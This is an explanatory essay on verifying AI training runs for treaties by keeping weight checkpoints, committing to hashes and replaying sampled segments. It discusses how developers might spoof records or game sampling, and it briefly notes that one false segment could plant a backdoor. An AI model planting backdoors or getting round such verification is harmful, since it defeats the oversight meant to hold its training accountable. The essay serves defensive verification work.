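# Checking a declared AI training run by keeping weight checkpoints and re-running parts of it

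## What a training run leaves behind and how a replay can check it

Replay is a proposed method for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer saves copies of the model at many points during training. An inspector picks a few of the stretches of training between consecutive copies, reruns them on other computers and checks whether the results match the developer's records. The proposal is part of a wider discussion of how states could verify an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model or a ban on certain training data.

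Such an agreement is hard to police from outside a data centre. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that a model meant for social benefit and one meant for criminal misuse need the same hardware, and that their training runs differ at most in code and data. An inspector who counts chips or reads a power meter can learn how much computing took place, but little about its purpose. The code, data and finished model would show the purpose, but developers want to keep these secret above all. Much of the design of replay comes from this conflict between inspection and secrecy.

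### Steps, checkpoints and the chain between them

To a computer, a neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to give an output. Before training, the weights usually hold random values. Training changes them in small steps. In each step the computer takes a batch, a small set of examples from the training data, runs the model on it and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

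$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla \hat{L}_{i-1}$$

where $W_i$ stands for the weights after step $i$, $\hat{L}$ for the average loss over the batch, $\nabla$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a number that the developer sets to govern the size of each step. If one weight stands at 0.500, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight after the step is 0.480. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times, over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of chips working together.

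The formula describes the simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. Developers of large models commonly use refinements such as Adam, which also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight. These averages are the optimizer state, and an inspector needs both them and the weights to repeat a step. Suppose a simplified algorithm moves each weight by the learning rate times a running average, and each new average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the current gradient. If the old average is 1.0, the weight in the example goes from 0.500 to 0.489. An inspector who had the right weights and batch but started the average at zero would get 0.498, and might suspect an honest developer of cheating. A checkpoint therefore means a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at one moment, which is everything the developer needs to resume training from that point.

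Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, put the general rule compactly. With $\theta_i$ for the weights, $s_i$ for the optimizer state and $d_i$ for the batch, a training step is a function

$$f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i) = (\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1})$$

in which $f$ stands for the code with all its settings, including the seeds from which the program generates its random numbers. Everything that happened before step $i$ affects step $i+1$ only through the weights and the optimizer state. A training run is thus a chain, in which each checkpoint follows from the one before it, the data in between and the code.

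An inspector can start a replay at any checkpoint, without repeating the months of computing that led up to it. If the starting weights are valid and the declared process leads from each checkpoint to the next, then the process does lead to the final weights. The starting weights need their own check because a developer could otherwise present weights from a long hidden run as the start of a short one. Jia and colleagues therefore ask for either starting weights drawn at random or an earlier model that has a valid record of its own.

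A segment is the stretch of steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. A training transcript is the full record of a run, made up of the code, settings, random seeds, checkpoints and the data in the order it was used.

### The two parties and the reason to cheat

The developer here is the party whose training run is being checked, backed by its state if the agreement is between states. The inspector checks the run on behalf of a treaty body or a rival state. The technical papers call the developer the prover and the inspector the verifier. Shavit had in mind both a government overseeing companies on its own territory and governments or an international body checking on other governments. The method has to be much more robust between states, because a state can use its intelligence services and engineers to try to defeat the check.

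Shavit models the developer as a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking a rule but breaks it only if it can still appear compliant. The check therefore only has to make exposure likely enough to deter cheating, and how likely that is depends on the stakes. Suppose that a hidden violation is worth $G$ to the developer, that the developer loses $L$ if exposed, and that the check exposes a violation with probability $p$. The developer should expect to lose by cheating once $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)G$. If $L$ is nine times $G$, the break-even probability of exposure is one in ten; if the two are equal, it is one in two. A larger penalty, which diplomats set, thus lowers the probability of detection that the replay must achieve.

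The same assumption explains why a developer cannot escape by withholding its files. Shavit compares withholding them to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which is an indication of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws the same parallel with nuclear non-proliferation. The assumption does not hold for a state that no longer cares whether others find out, and replay offers no protection against such a state.

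The developer also needs a way to bind itself to its records without handing them over. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash, whatever the file's size. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. When a developer sends the inspector the hash of a checkpoint, it makes a commitment, which means it can no longer swap the checkpoint for another. It does this without revealing any weights. Commitments usually include a secret random value, which is combined with the file before hashing. Without it, an inspector could guess at a file with few possible contents, such as a list of settings, by hashing each guess and looking for a match.

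### The check from record to follow-up

During training, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals and keeps the code, settings, random seeds and data order that connect them. It sends the inspector commitments (hashes) to these files early, before it knows which ones will be checked. The inspector then picks a few segments at random. The developer loads the files for those segments onto a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of computers that both sides accept. The two sides confirm that the files match their hashes and rerun the training from the first checkpoint of each segment. They compare the resulting weights with the developer's declared checkpoint for the end of the segment, and count the segment as a match if the difference is within an agreed tolerance. Only the verdict leaves the cluster. If a segment fails, the inspector asks for an explanation and replays more of the run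 before alleging a violation.

Shavit gives four reasons why repeating the entire run, though simpler, is unworkable. The developer would probably refuse to reveal its data, weights and settings. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original. Small hardware differences make even two honest repetitions diverge. And the developer might be able to construct a false transcript, called a spoof, that leads to exactly the same weights. Sampling reduces the computing needed, the trusted cluster is meant to keep the developer's information secret, and the tolerance allows for hardware differences. Researchers' progress is least secure on the fourth problem, spoofs.

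A replay checks whether the declared process produced the weights. An inspector with an authentic transcript can also determine whether that process was allowed, which the replay itself does not test. Shavit lists what an inspector could learn from such a transcript: the total computation, the contents of the training data, the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the resulting model's performance on agreed tests. An agreement could set rules that combine these properties, for instance by capping the test score of any model that received more than a given amount of training in writing code.

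A successful replay alone cannot rule out other, undeclared runs by the developer. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of declarations and the absence of undeclared computing as separate goals, each with its own methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for known data centres in which the inspector hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of the facility, and the developer must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

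### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea began outside arms control. Jia and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. They also wanted a model owner who farms out parts of the training to other people's computers to be able to check that the work was done correctly. Their scheme required no change to the training algorithm beyond extra record-keeping. It relied on the many random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. A thief may have the finished weights, the architecture and even the whole dataset, but not the record of those choices. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a plausible record by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as training the model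 honestly. Other researchers later demonstrated spoofs that evaded the original procedure.

Two years later, Shavit applied the idea to treaties, where the problem is harder. The suspect in an ownership dispute is an outsider who never did the training and wants an easy way to fake it, but under a treaty it is the developer, who did carry out a run and can use the true transcript to construct a false one. The developer may also be willing to put more resources into the forgery than the run required, whereas Jia and colleagues counted as a spoof only what took fewer resources than honest training. Shavit named this version proof-of-training-transcript and left the search for a provably secure and efficient protocol to future research.

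His proposal also tied the transcript to particular machines. Software built into each chip would, at random moments, copy the portion of the weights then in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript leading to each one. To choose the sample, inspectors would use a register of chip owners kept from the factory onwards. Replay connects the hash on a chip to an account of what the chip was doing. Without the hash, an inspector would have only the developer's word that the run in the transcript took place on those machines.

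Two broad surveys then included replay among many other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects powerful AI to cause human extinction unless current conditions change. It lists replay among the ways to show that known chips are not taking part in a forbidden run. Every segment that replays correctly accounts for some chip time, and the developer tries to show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, combine replay with power meters and similar sensors outside the chips. The sensors provide an estimate of how much computing a data centre did, and replay tests whether the declared work is real and adds up to that total.

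In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. They found that only three include replay, the re-running of declared work, while seven provide for on-site inspectors.

### How close the method is to use

Scher and Thiergart rated a registry of training transcripts "High", meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimated that it would take less than a year to design and implement. They rated partial re-running "Medium", meaning that it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably accomplish in a year, and estimated one to five years. For both estimates, they assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say that they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The difference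 between the two ratings is probably more informative than the number of years. Developers could start keeping records almost at once, while re-running needs a computing facility that both sides trust, which does not exist yet and which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, from March 2026, again recommends re-running a fraction of a data centre's activity on mutually trusted hardware, and does not revise the estimate. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published a month later, is less hopeful. It sorts twenty mechanisms into four classes of technical maturity and puts proof-of-learning and its treaty version in the second lowest, "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That seems fair for a system that could withstand a hostile state, but it is too harsh for the basic technique, since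 Jia and colleagues released working code in 2021. Baker and colleagues gave no timetable in 2025, but their list of unfinished work includes tests for code and data designed to fool a partial replay, the construction of trusted clusters, and pilot programmes. One pilot they describe, by the UK AI Security Institute with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, concerned confidential safety evaluations of a model and did not involve replaying its training.

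The newest implementations come from researchers who worry about the reliability of scientific papers. Liu and Sharma built a system that records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a step only occasionally. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters (another word for weights). For a model of 2.02 billion, they report that training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is good evidence that detailed record-keeping need not slow training down much. It is weaker evidence that the system would work for treaties, because the fast version depends on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter what that program does, but a state with physical control of the computers would try to.

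*SciCheck* (2026) stays closer to the original idea of saved checkpoints and sampled segments. A scientist commits to the checkpoints of a run, and random numbers generated after the commitment determine which segments a second scientist re-runs. But the second scientist can see the checkpoints and data, and few frontier model developers would give a rival state that access.

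## Keeping the record and fixing it before the inspector chooses

An inspector can re-run a segment only if the developer has kept a record of everything that affected it. The developer must also commit to this record before it knows which segments the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could prepare genuine records for those segments and omit or falsify the rest.

### What the developer has to keep

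*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) adds the hardware and the software beneath the training code to the items in Shavit's training transcript. Hatta had a different purpose, which was to define a standard for open-source AI that would let outsiders rebuild a model exactly. For a single segment, the two lists together contain the following items.

| What the developer keeps | What goes wrong in a replay without it |
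|---|---|
| Weights at the start and end of the segment | The inspector has no starting point, or nothing to compare the result with |
| Optimizer state | The first steps move the weights by the wrong amounts |
| Random seeds, and the position reached in each random sequence | The program makes different random choices, for example about how to crop a training image |
| Training data and its order | The gradients come from other examples, and the weights move elsewhere |
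| Training code and settings | The update rule or the size of the steps differs |
| Versions of the software libraries | The same line of code may lead to different calculations on the chip |
| Chip type | The chip adds up long sums in another order, and the last digits differ |
| Parallel layout (how the developer split the work among chips) | Chips may receive different examples and combine their gradients in another order |

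A replay with the wrong data or learning rate ends up far from the declared checkpoint. A different library, chip or layout often causes only small differences, because it can change the order of long sums and computers round after each addition. The tolerance has to cover whatever differences remain after the inspector matches the recorded setup. If the developer's record of its machines is incomplete, the inspector needs a wider tolerance, which gives a dishonest developer more room to tamper. An agreement should therefore require the developer to record the library, chip and layout too, however minor they look.

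Recording the random seed is not always enough to reproduce the random numbers used in training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone could repeat any step exactly on ordinary hardware. The paper notes that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce three different random sequences from the same seed. Even on one Nvidia chip, the numbers depend on how the program divides its work. Gensyn therefore used a generator that calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same on every machine. A developer with a conventional generator has to save the generator's internal state in every checkpoint. *SciCheck* similarly requires checkpoints for image models to include the state of the random flips and crops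 applied to the training pictures.

The order of the data causes the same difficulty. In conventional training software, the batches change when the number of machines changes, and a large run may lose machines and continue on fewer. Donaghy and colleagues instead defined one fixed stream of text, which the cluster divides among however many chips it has. They can resume the stream at any point from a small file that records how many documents have been used from each source, how many passes through each source are complete, the state of the random generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last training example.

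Real runs also contain interruptions, and these belong in the transcript. Engineering problems split the Open-1B run into seven parts, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The program also skipped ten of the 80,957 updates, under a rule that drops five updates whenever the gradient grows too large. An inspector who applied those updates would get different weights, but a replay would skip them automatically because the rule was part of the training code. If an engineer manually skips a bad batch or lowers the learning rate, the developer has to log the decision and the step at which it took effect.

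### How much space the checkpoints take

Checkpoints make up most of the record. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters for 100,000 steps. Each weight, stored as a 32-bit number, takes 4 bytes, and the two running averages that Adam keeps for it take another 8. At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes (TB), which is in the same range as Shavit's 2023 estimate that a checkpoint "may require terabytes". The size depends somewhat on the number format. Gensyn stored the weights of Open-1B as 16-bit numbers and the averages as 32-bit numbers, using 10 bytes per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes for the whole model.

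The developer can save space by storing checkpoints less often, but each segment then becomes longer. The table below gives calculated figures for the trillion-parameter example, assuming a 90-day run and a trusted cluster one hundredth as fast as the original.

| Steps between checkpoints | Segments | Storage | Time for one segment in the original run | Time to replay it on the trusted cluster |
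|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 12 petabytes (PB) | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 PB | 22 hours | 90 days |

A run split into 1,000 segments has 1,001 end points, but the developer doesn't need to store the initial weights if a short seed generates them, as Shavit recommends. Storing a tenth as many checkpoints makes each replay ten times as long, and few inspectors could wait three months for the result of one segment. A larger trusted cluster would shorten the wait, but it would cost more and be harder to guard.

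A 12-petabyte archive is large but feasible. Saving 12 TB every 2.2 hours requires writing about 1.5 gigabytes per second, a modest rate for a cluster of thousands of chips. Assuming $30 per terabyte, the disks for one copy would cost $360,000, before servers, electricity and backups. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent increase in computing costs far more readily than a 20 per cent increase. For a $100 million run, 1 per cent would be $1 million. Baker and colleagues judge that storing data for verification adds little cost or delay.

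The training data takes much less space than the checkpoints, at least for text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the example run used 20 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each, the data would fill 80 TB, less than the space needed for seven checkpoints.

Another way to save space is open to developers who may achieve bitwise reproducibility, which means that repeating a computation gives exactly the same bits. They could hash the weights every 100 steps but store them only every 1,000. If the inspector chose a segment between stored checkpoints, the developer would recompute the missing checkpoint from the last one stored before it and show that it matched the earlier hash. Gensyn did much the same when it restarted Open-1B after an interruption, recomputing some steps and comparing their hashes with the earlier ones. This method would not work if repetitions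 differed even in the last digit, because the hashes would not match.

How long the developer must keep the records depends on the agreement. In Shavit's plan, the developer keeps the transcript until the inspector has checked it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, sees an advantage in keeping records for longer, because inspectors could recheck old files with better software and a cheating developer would have to guess what future tests might find. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about deterrence. Existing rules can require data to be kept for a much shorter time. Cankaya mentions one that, until May 2026, required US federal agencies at the highest level of logging to keep full recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours.

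Long storage is expensive and also creates a security risk. The archive stays with the developer, but it contains many working versions of the model, any of which a thief could use. If the record includes conversations with customers, storing it also puts their privacy at risk, a problem that Baker and colleagues raise for stored user data. Some developers may therefore prefer early inspection, after which they can delete files. In *SciCheck*, the scientist can delete undrawn checkpoints even while training continues.

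### From a thousand files to one hash

In principle the developer could send the inspector a separate hash for every file. A Merkle tree lets it send a single hash that covers them all. Suppose there are four checkpoints, $C_1$ to $C_4$, and $H$ is the hash function. The developer first hashes each checkpoint, giving $h_1$ to $h_4$. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left:

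$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

The last hash, $R$, is the root. The developer sends the root to the inspector and keeps everything else.

If the inspector later chooses a segment that starts at $C_3$, the developer loads $C_3$ onto the trusted cluster and supplies two hashes, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, which form the path for that file. The cluster hashes $C_3$, combines the result with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root the inspector already holds. If they match, $C_3$ is the file the developer committed to. The order in which the hashes combine also fixes the file's place in the series, so the developer cannot present the third checkpoint as the fourth.

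For 1,000 checkpoints, the path consists of ten hashes, or 320 bytes. This saves little, since a list of all 1,000 hashes would take only 32 kilobytes. The saving is larger for the training data. If the developer cuts 20 trillion tokens into examples of 4,096 tokens each, it has about 4.9 billion examples, and a list of their hashes would fill 156 gigabytes. With a Merkle tree, the inspector holds one 32-byte hash and the path for any one example is about one kilobyte, so the inspector can ask for a random sample of the data without receiving a hash of every example.

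Hashing takes time. Gensyn hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state of Open-1B at every step, which took about six seconds per step, roughly a fifth of the running time on its 48 chips. The program first had to copy everything from the AI chips to the ordinary processors beside them, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the delay by hashing on the AI chips instead. A developer that needs hashes only for its checkpoints can hash less often. At one hash every 100 steps, the same method would have added about 0.3 per cent to the running time (arithmetic).

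The developer has to be able to produce every file it has committed to. Cankaya treats a missing file, or one that does not match its hash, as an outright failure of the check. If the file matches but the replay gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because there may be an innocent technical reason. Losing a file to a broken disk could therefore put an honest developer in breach of the agreement, so it would be wise to keep a second copy. In the example, this raises the archive from 12 PB to 24 PB.

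### Secret values, joined segments and a late draw

The secret random value that goes into a commitment matters more for training data than for checkpoints. Nobody could guess the trillion weights of a checkpoint, so its hash reveals nothing useful, but much training data is public. In Shavit's procedure, the developer reports a sequence of hashes of its training examples. If these were made without the random value, an inspector could split a well-known book or a rival's leaked document into examples the same way, hash them, and look for a match. The inspector could also see whether two runs used the same data.

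Each item therefore needs its own random value $r_i$, so that $h_i = H(r_i, C_i)$. The developer reveals $r_i$ only inside the trusted cluster, when it opens that item. If all items shared one value, anyone who learned it from one opened item could test guesses about the others. The developer has to store these values as carefully as the items themselves, since without $r_i$ it cannot show that $C_i$ matches the commitment $h_i$.

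The commitments must also join the segments into one run. If the developer committed to each segment separately, with its own start and end, it could present genuine segments from several runs as one run. Each segment would replay correctly, even though no single run had produced them all. *SciCheck* has this gap in its present form, so a scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. *SciCheck* proposes to check that the weights at the end of each segment are identical to those at the start of the next, and that the final weights are identical to those of the submitted model. The inspector can do this by comparing hashes, without seeing any weights.

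A developer can meet the requirement most simply by committing to one series of checkpoints, each of which ends one segment and starts the next. These shared checkpoints should include the optimizer state. *SciCheck* records it at the start of a segment but compares only the weights at the end, so a developer could alter the optimizer state at every boundary and change the training steps that follow. With a shared series, a developer can still join two runs, but the join has to occupy a segment of its own, which will fail if the inspector replays it. In the example, that is one segment in 1,000. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that random replays would find such a join, and recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment.

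The inspector's choice has to depend on random numbers generated after the developer hands over the root. If the developer knew that the inspector would replay segments 12, 340 and 871, it could run only those three and invent the others. *SciCheck* proposes using the hash of the next block of entries on a shared ledger, which neither party can know in advance.

If the choice of segments were calculated from the root, which both sides already hold, the developer could manipulate it. Suppose half of the segments are false and the inspector replays ten. A random choice would miss all the false ones about one time in 1,000. Before handing over the root, the developer could change the secret random value of one small file, work out the new root and see which segments it would select. After roughly 1,000 attempts, which take only a moment of computing, the developer would probably have a root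 that led the inspector to ten genuine segments.

### Committing to data and settings before training

A developer can commit to a checkpoint only after computing it, but the settings and most of the training data exist before the run, so Shavit suggests that the developer commit to them at the start. A developer that has trained a model on forbidden data might want a record that shows only permitted data. If it writes the record afterwards, it already knows the final weights and can search for permitted examples, and an order for them, that appear to produce those weights. With an early commitment, it would have to choose the examples before it knew what weights they needed to produce. In Shavit's design, the chip's own software would log the hash of this commitment to prove that it came before any weights recorded on the same chip.

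Baker and colleagues add that the order of the data should be verifiably random, which they think defeats any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. The developer could first commit to the whole dataset. Both sides would then generate a seed that neither could have predicted, and an agreed formula would turn the seed into an order. Open-1B shows that such a formula is practical, since one seed determines how its sources mix, the order of the files within each source and the order of the documents within each file. Gensyn itself chose the seed, 42. That is harmless in an open release, but under a treaty a developer could try many seeds in private and declare the one that suited it.

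Baker and colleagues also describe how the two sides could exchange values during the run to show roughly when a piece of computing was done. If the developer has to use a random number from the inspector in the next stretch of training, the results must date from after the inspector supplied it. If the developer then has to send a commitment by a deadline, the results must have existed by then. A forger would have to keep pace with the declared run, and could not spend a year afterwards perfecting a false one. The inspector should record when each commitment arrives, since the developer could falsify a date in its own files. Cankaya's system works this way, with both sides recording when they receive the hashes.

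Committing to a training plan early can conflict with ordinary engineering practice. Some developers arrange data deliberately, for instance from easy to hard, and Baker and colleagues concede that a random order only partly suits such training. Developers also change their plans when a run goes badly. An agreement could allow amendments if the developer commits to each one before it takes effect. If the developer restarts from, say, step 40,000 with different settings, it should immediately record which continuation it has abandoned. Otherwise it could keep both versions of the run and decide later which to call the real one.

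*SciCheck* avoids much of this by leaving experiments out of the record. A scientist tries settings freely and then posts a plan for the one run that others should check. If that run fails, the scientist posts another plan, and the ledger keeps both. A treaty could hardly exempt experiments, because a forbidden run might pass as one. Shavit would require a transcript for every run that inspectors found on the chips they sampled, even a small one, because without one they could not tell whether the weights came from a small run or a large one.

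### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. The developer gives it a set of tasks, such as programming problems, and the model writes answers. A program or a second model scores them, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model writes the answers for the next step, so the data for step 5,001 depends on the weights after step 5,000, and nobody can list it before the run begins.

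To make such a segment repeatable, the developer has to log the tasks, every answer token by token, and the scores. It also has to log which version of the weights wrote each answer, because the chips that write answers may lag a few updates behind the chips that train. If the training algorithm uses the probability the model gave each token when writing it, as many do, the log needs those probabilities too. If the model ran code or searched the web, the developer has to keep what came back, since a web page may have changed by the time of the replay. The developer also has to keep the scoring program, or the scoring model with its weights. Shavit singles out reinforcement learning with a learned scoring model as a case where training is especially hard to make repeatable. Storage is less of a problem, since one trillion generated tokens, with 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability,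 take 8 TB, less than one checkpoint in the earlier example.

The developer can still commit to the tasks, the scoring program, the settings and the seeds in advance. It can commit to the answers only as the model produces them, ideally to each batch before the update that uses it. This stops the developer from rewriting the answers later, but it gives weaker protection than an early commitment to a fixed dataset, because the developer knows the current weights when it fixes each batch. It could have the model write 100 answers to each task and keep only those that push the weights in a direction it wants.

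Shavit found no obvious way to extend early commitment to this kind of training. Baker and colleagues agree that a random data order cannot work when the data does not yet exist. They suggest that inspectors instead check whether the method of generating data leaves room for manipulation. A random generator like that of Open-1B could help. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. If an agreed seed, the task number and the token's position in the answer determined every random pick, the developer would have only one valid answer to each task and could not choose among 100 answers.

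An ordinary replay does not test whether the developer followed such a rule. The inspector takes the logged answers and scores, repeats the updates and compares the weights. The weights would match even if the model had not written those answers. A developer could insert text written by a larger, undeclared model, or forbidden material on weapons, and falsely label it as the model's own work.

To check where the answers came from, the inspector needs a second replay, which generates them again. The developer loads the weights that supposedly produced a batch of answers. The trusted cluster then runs them on the same tasks, with the same seeds and settings, and compares the new answers with the log. The inspector could repeat only a random sample of the answers, using the method Baker and colleagues propose for checking a model's declared use. The cluster can also rerun the scoring program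 on the sampled answers. It cannot repeat a search of the live web, so the inspector would have to accept the logged results or examine them separately.

The second replay is difficult because the developer saves checkpoints only at intervals, while the model writes answers with new weights after each update. To test an answer from step 5,050, the inspector has to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and repeat 50 updates. If rounding makes the recomputed weights slightly different, the model may pick another token somewhere in its answer, and every later token then follows from a different text, so an honest log could look false. The inspector can avoid this by testing answers written by the saved checkpoints themselves, as long as the developer cannot predict which ones. It could also give the model the logged answer and check, token by token, whether each pick was likely, so that one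 difference does not affect the rest of the check. Baker and colleagues think that developers can control the random behaviour of hardware with little overhead when a model only generates output. That would make the second replay more practical than it first appears, though it still depends on having the right weights.

### True and false records

A developer can hash an invented file as easily as a genuine one. When the developer later opens the commitment, the inspector learns that the file existed when the commitment arrived and has not changed since, but not how the developer made it or on which machines. Shavit's chip snapshots are meant to link the file to the hardware.

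A developer that invented a complete run and delivered every commitment on schedule could therefore open each file. The inspector could expose the fraud only by replaying a false segment or finding something in the files that no honest run would produce.

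## Choosing which segments to re-run and how many

After the developer has committed to its record, the inspector decides how many segments to replay and how to pick them. The right number depends mainly on how much of the record would be false if the developer had cheated.

### The chance of hitting a false segment

Suppose that a share $p$ of the segments is false and that the inspector picks one segment at random. The chance of picking a true one is $1-p$. After $k$ independent picks, the chance that all of them were true is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of having picked at least one false segment is

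$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a tenth of the run is false, ten picks include a false segment with a probability of $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. Solving for $k$ gives the number of picks needed to reach a chosen probability:

$$k \geq \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of the run that is false | Picks for a 10% chance | Picks for a 50% chance | Picks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 29 |
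| 1% | 11 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |

For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment, the number of picks needed is roughly three divided by the false share. Deterrence may need a far lower chance. If a one-in-ten chance of exposure is the break-even point for cheating, 11 picks are enough to deter a violation that takes up 1 per cent of the run. Cankaya adds that a developer who wants to stay hidden has to avoid exposure every time. A developer who cheats in ten runs, with a one-in-ten chance of exposure in each, has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed at least once.

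The formula does not include the total number of segments. An inspector needs about 299 picks to find a 1 per cent violation whether the run has 100,000 segments or ten million, so checking a larger run to the same level of confidence does not take more computing. Cankaya also uses the formula to interpret a clean result. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the record is false. After 3,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent.

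These figures assume that every replay of a false segment exposes it. If replays exposed only half of the false segments they tested, the inspector would need 59 picks instead of 29 to find a 10 per cent violation. If the developer could build false segments that always replayed correctly, no number of picks would expose the violation.

The formula also gives every segment the same chance of selection, whatever its length. A developer free to set the boundaries could put all its false steps into one long segment, so the two sides should agree on segment lengths before training. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, for example, the model owner publishes the number of steps and the replay stride, which sets the spacing of the replays, before the provider starts.

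### Which violations sampling deters

The running example has 1,000 segments of 100 steps each. An inspector would not replay the same segment twice, and drawing without repetition lowers the numbers somewhat when the sample is a large part of the whole. If $m$ of $N$ segments are false, the probability becomes

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the number of possible samples that avoid every false segment, divided by the number of all possible samples. The last column below again assumes a trusted cluster one hundredth as fast as the developer's, which takes nine days per segment.

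| False segments out of 1,000 | Replays for a 95% chance | Share of the run repeated | Time on the trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 2.9% | 9 months |
| 10 | 258 | 26% | 6.4 years |
| 1 | 950 | 95% | 23 years |

To complete the 258 replays in 90 days, the trusted cluster would need to be about a quarter as fast as the developer's. The small cluster assumed here could replay ten segments in that time. Its chance of finding at least one false segment would be 65 per cent if there were 100 of them, slightly less than 10 per cent if there were ten, and 1 per cent if there were one.

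Sampling therefore works well against long violations. If a developer spends nine of the 90 days on a secret project and fabricates the record for those days, 29 replays will very probably expose it. The first replay should expose a violation that affects every step, such as a few forbidden examples in each batch, because the declared data would produce different weights.

A short violation is much harder to find, and it can be just as valuable. With 29 replays, the chance of finding one false segment is 2.9 per cent, so the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain to deter the developer. One segment lasts 2.2 hours on the developer's cluster. In that time the developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers. It could also use the segment to switch to weights from a second run whose earlier part it never declared, so one false segment can hide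 weeks of training.

### Hashing every step

The inspector can re-run less of the training by drawing smaller pieces of it. Ten false segments contain 1,000 false steps, which is 1 per cent of the 100,000 steps in the example. If the developer commits to a hash of the weights and optimizer state after every step, the inspector can draw 299 single steps and find the violation with the same 95 per cent probability. The inspector then repeats 0.3 per cent of the run instead of 26 per cent, and the small trusted cluster finishes in 27 days instead of 6.4 years. Cankaya makes the same point about checks on a model's use, where repeating single passes through the model takes less compute than repeating whole answers.

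The developer still stores a checkpoint only every 100 steps and recomputes the states in between when the inspector needs them. If step 5,050 is drawn, the developer starts from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and recomputes the state just before step 5,050 on its own machines. That state must match the earlier hash. The trusted cluster then runs step 5,050 and compares the hash of the result with the next hash in the series.

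On average, the developer repeats about 50 steps for each draw, or 15,000 steps for all 299. That is about 15 per cent of the run, or two weeks on the original cluster. This moves most of the work from the scarce trusted cluster to the developer's plentiful chips. Storing a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps would cut the archive to a tenth of its size, but the developer would then have to repeat about two thirds of the run, even if it handled all the draws between two checkpoints in a single pass.

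The saving applies only to false steps that lie close together. If the developer alters one step in each of ten segments, only ten of the 100,000 steps are false, and the inspector would have to draw nearly 26,000 steps, again about a quarter of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the developer alters a single step, the inspector would again have to draw 95 per cent of the run for the same chance.

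The method also needs bitwise reproducibility, both when the developer recovers a state and when the trusted cluster repeats the step. In 2021, Jia and colleagues considered combining hashes in a Merkle tree but decided against it because honest repetitions differed slightly. They mention hashes that give similar files similar results, but they expected it to be hard to find one limit on the allowed difference that would suit every run. Hashing at every step also slows training, as it did in the Open-1B run.

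### Random draws or the largest changes

In Jia and colleagues' procedure, the inspector measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, then replays the segments with the largest movements in each epoch (one full pass through the training data). Honest training usually moves the weights by small amounts, while a forger who takes shortcuts is likely to leave large jumps.

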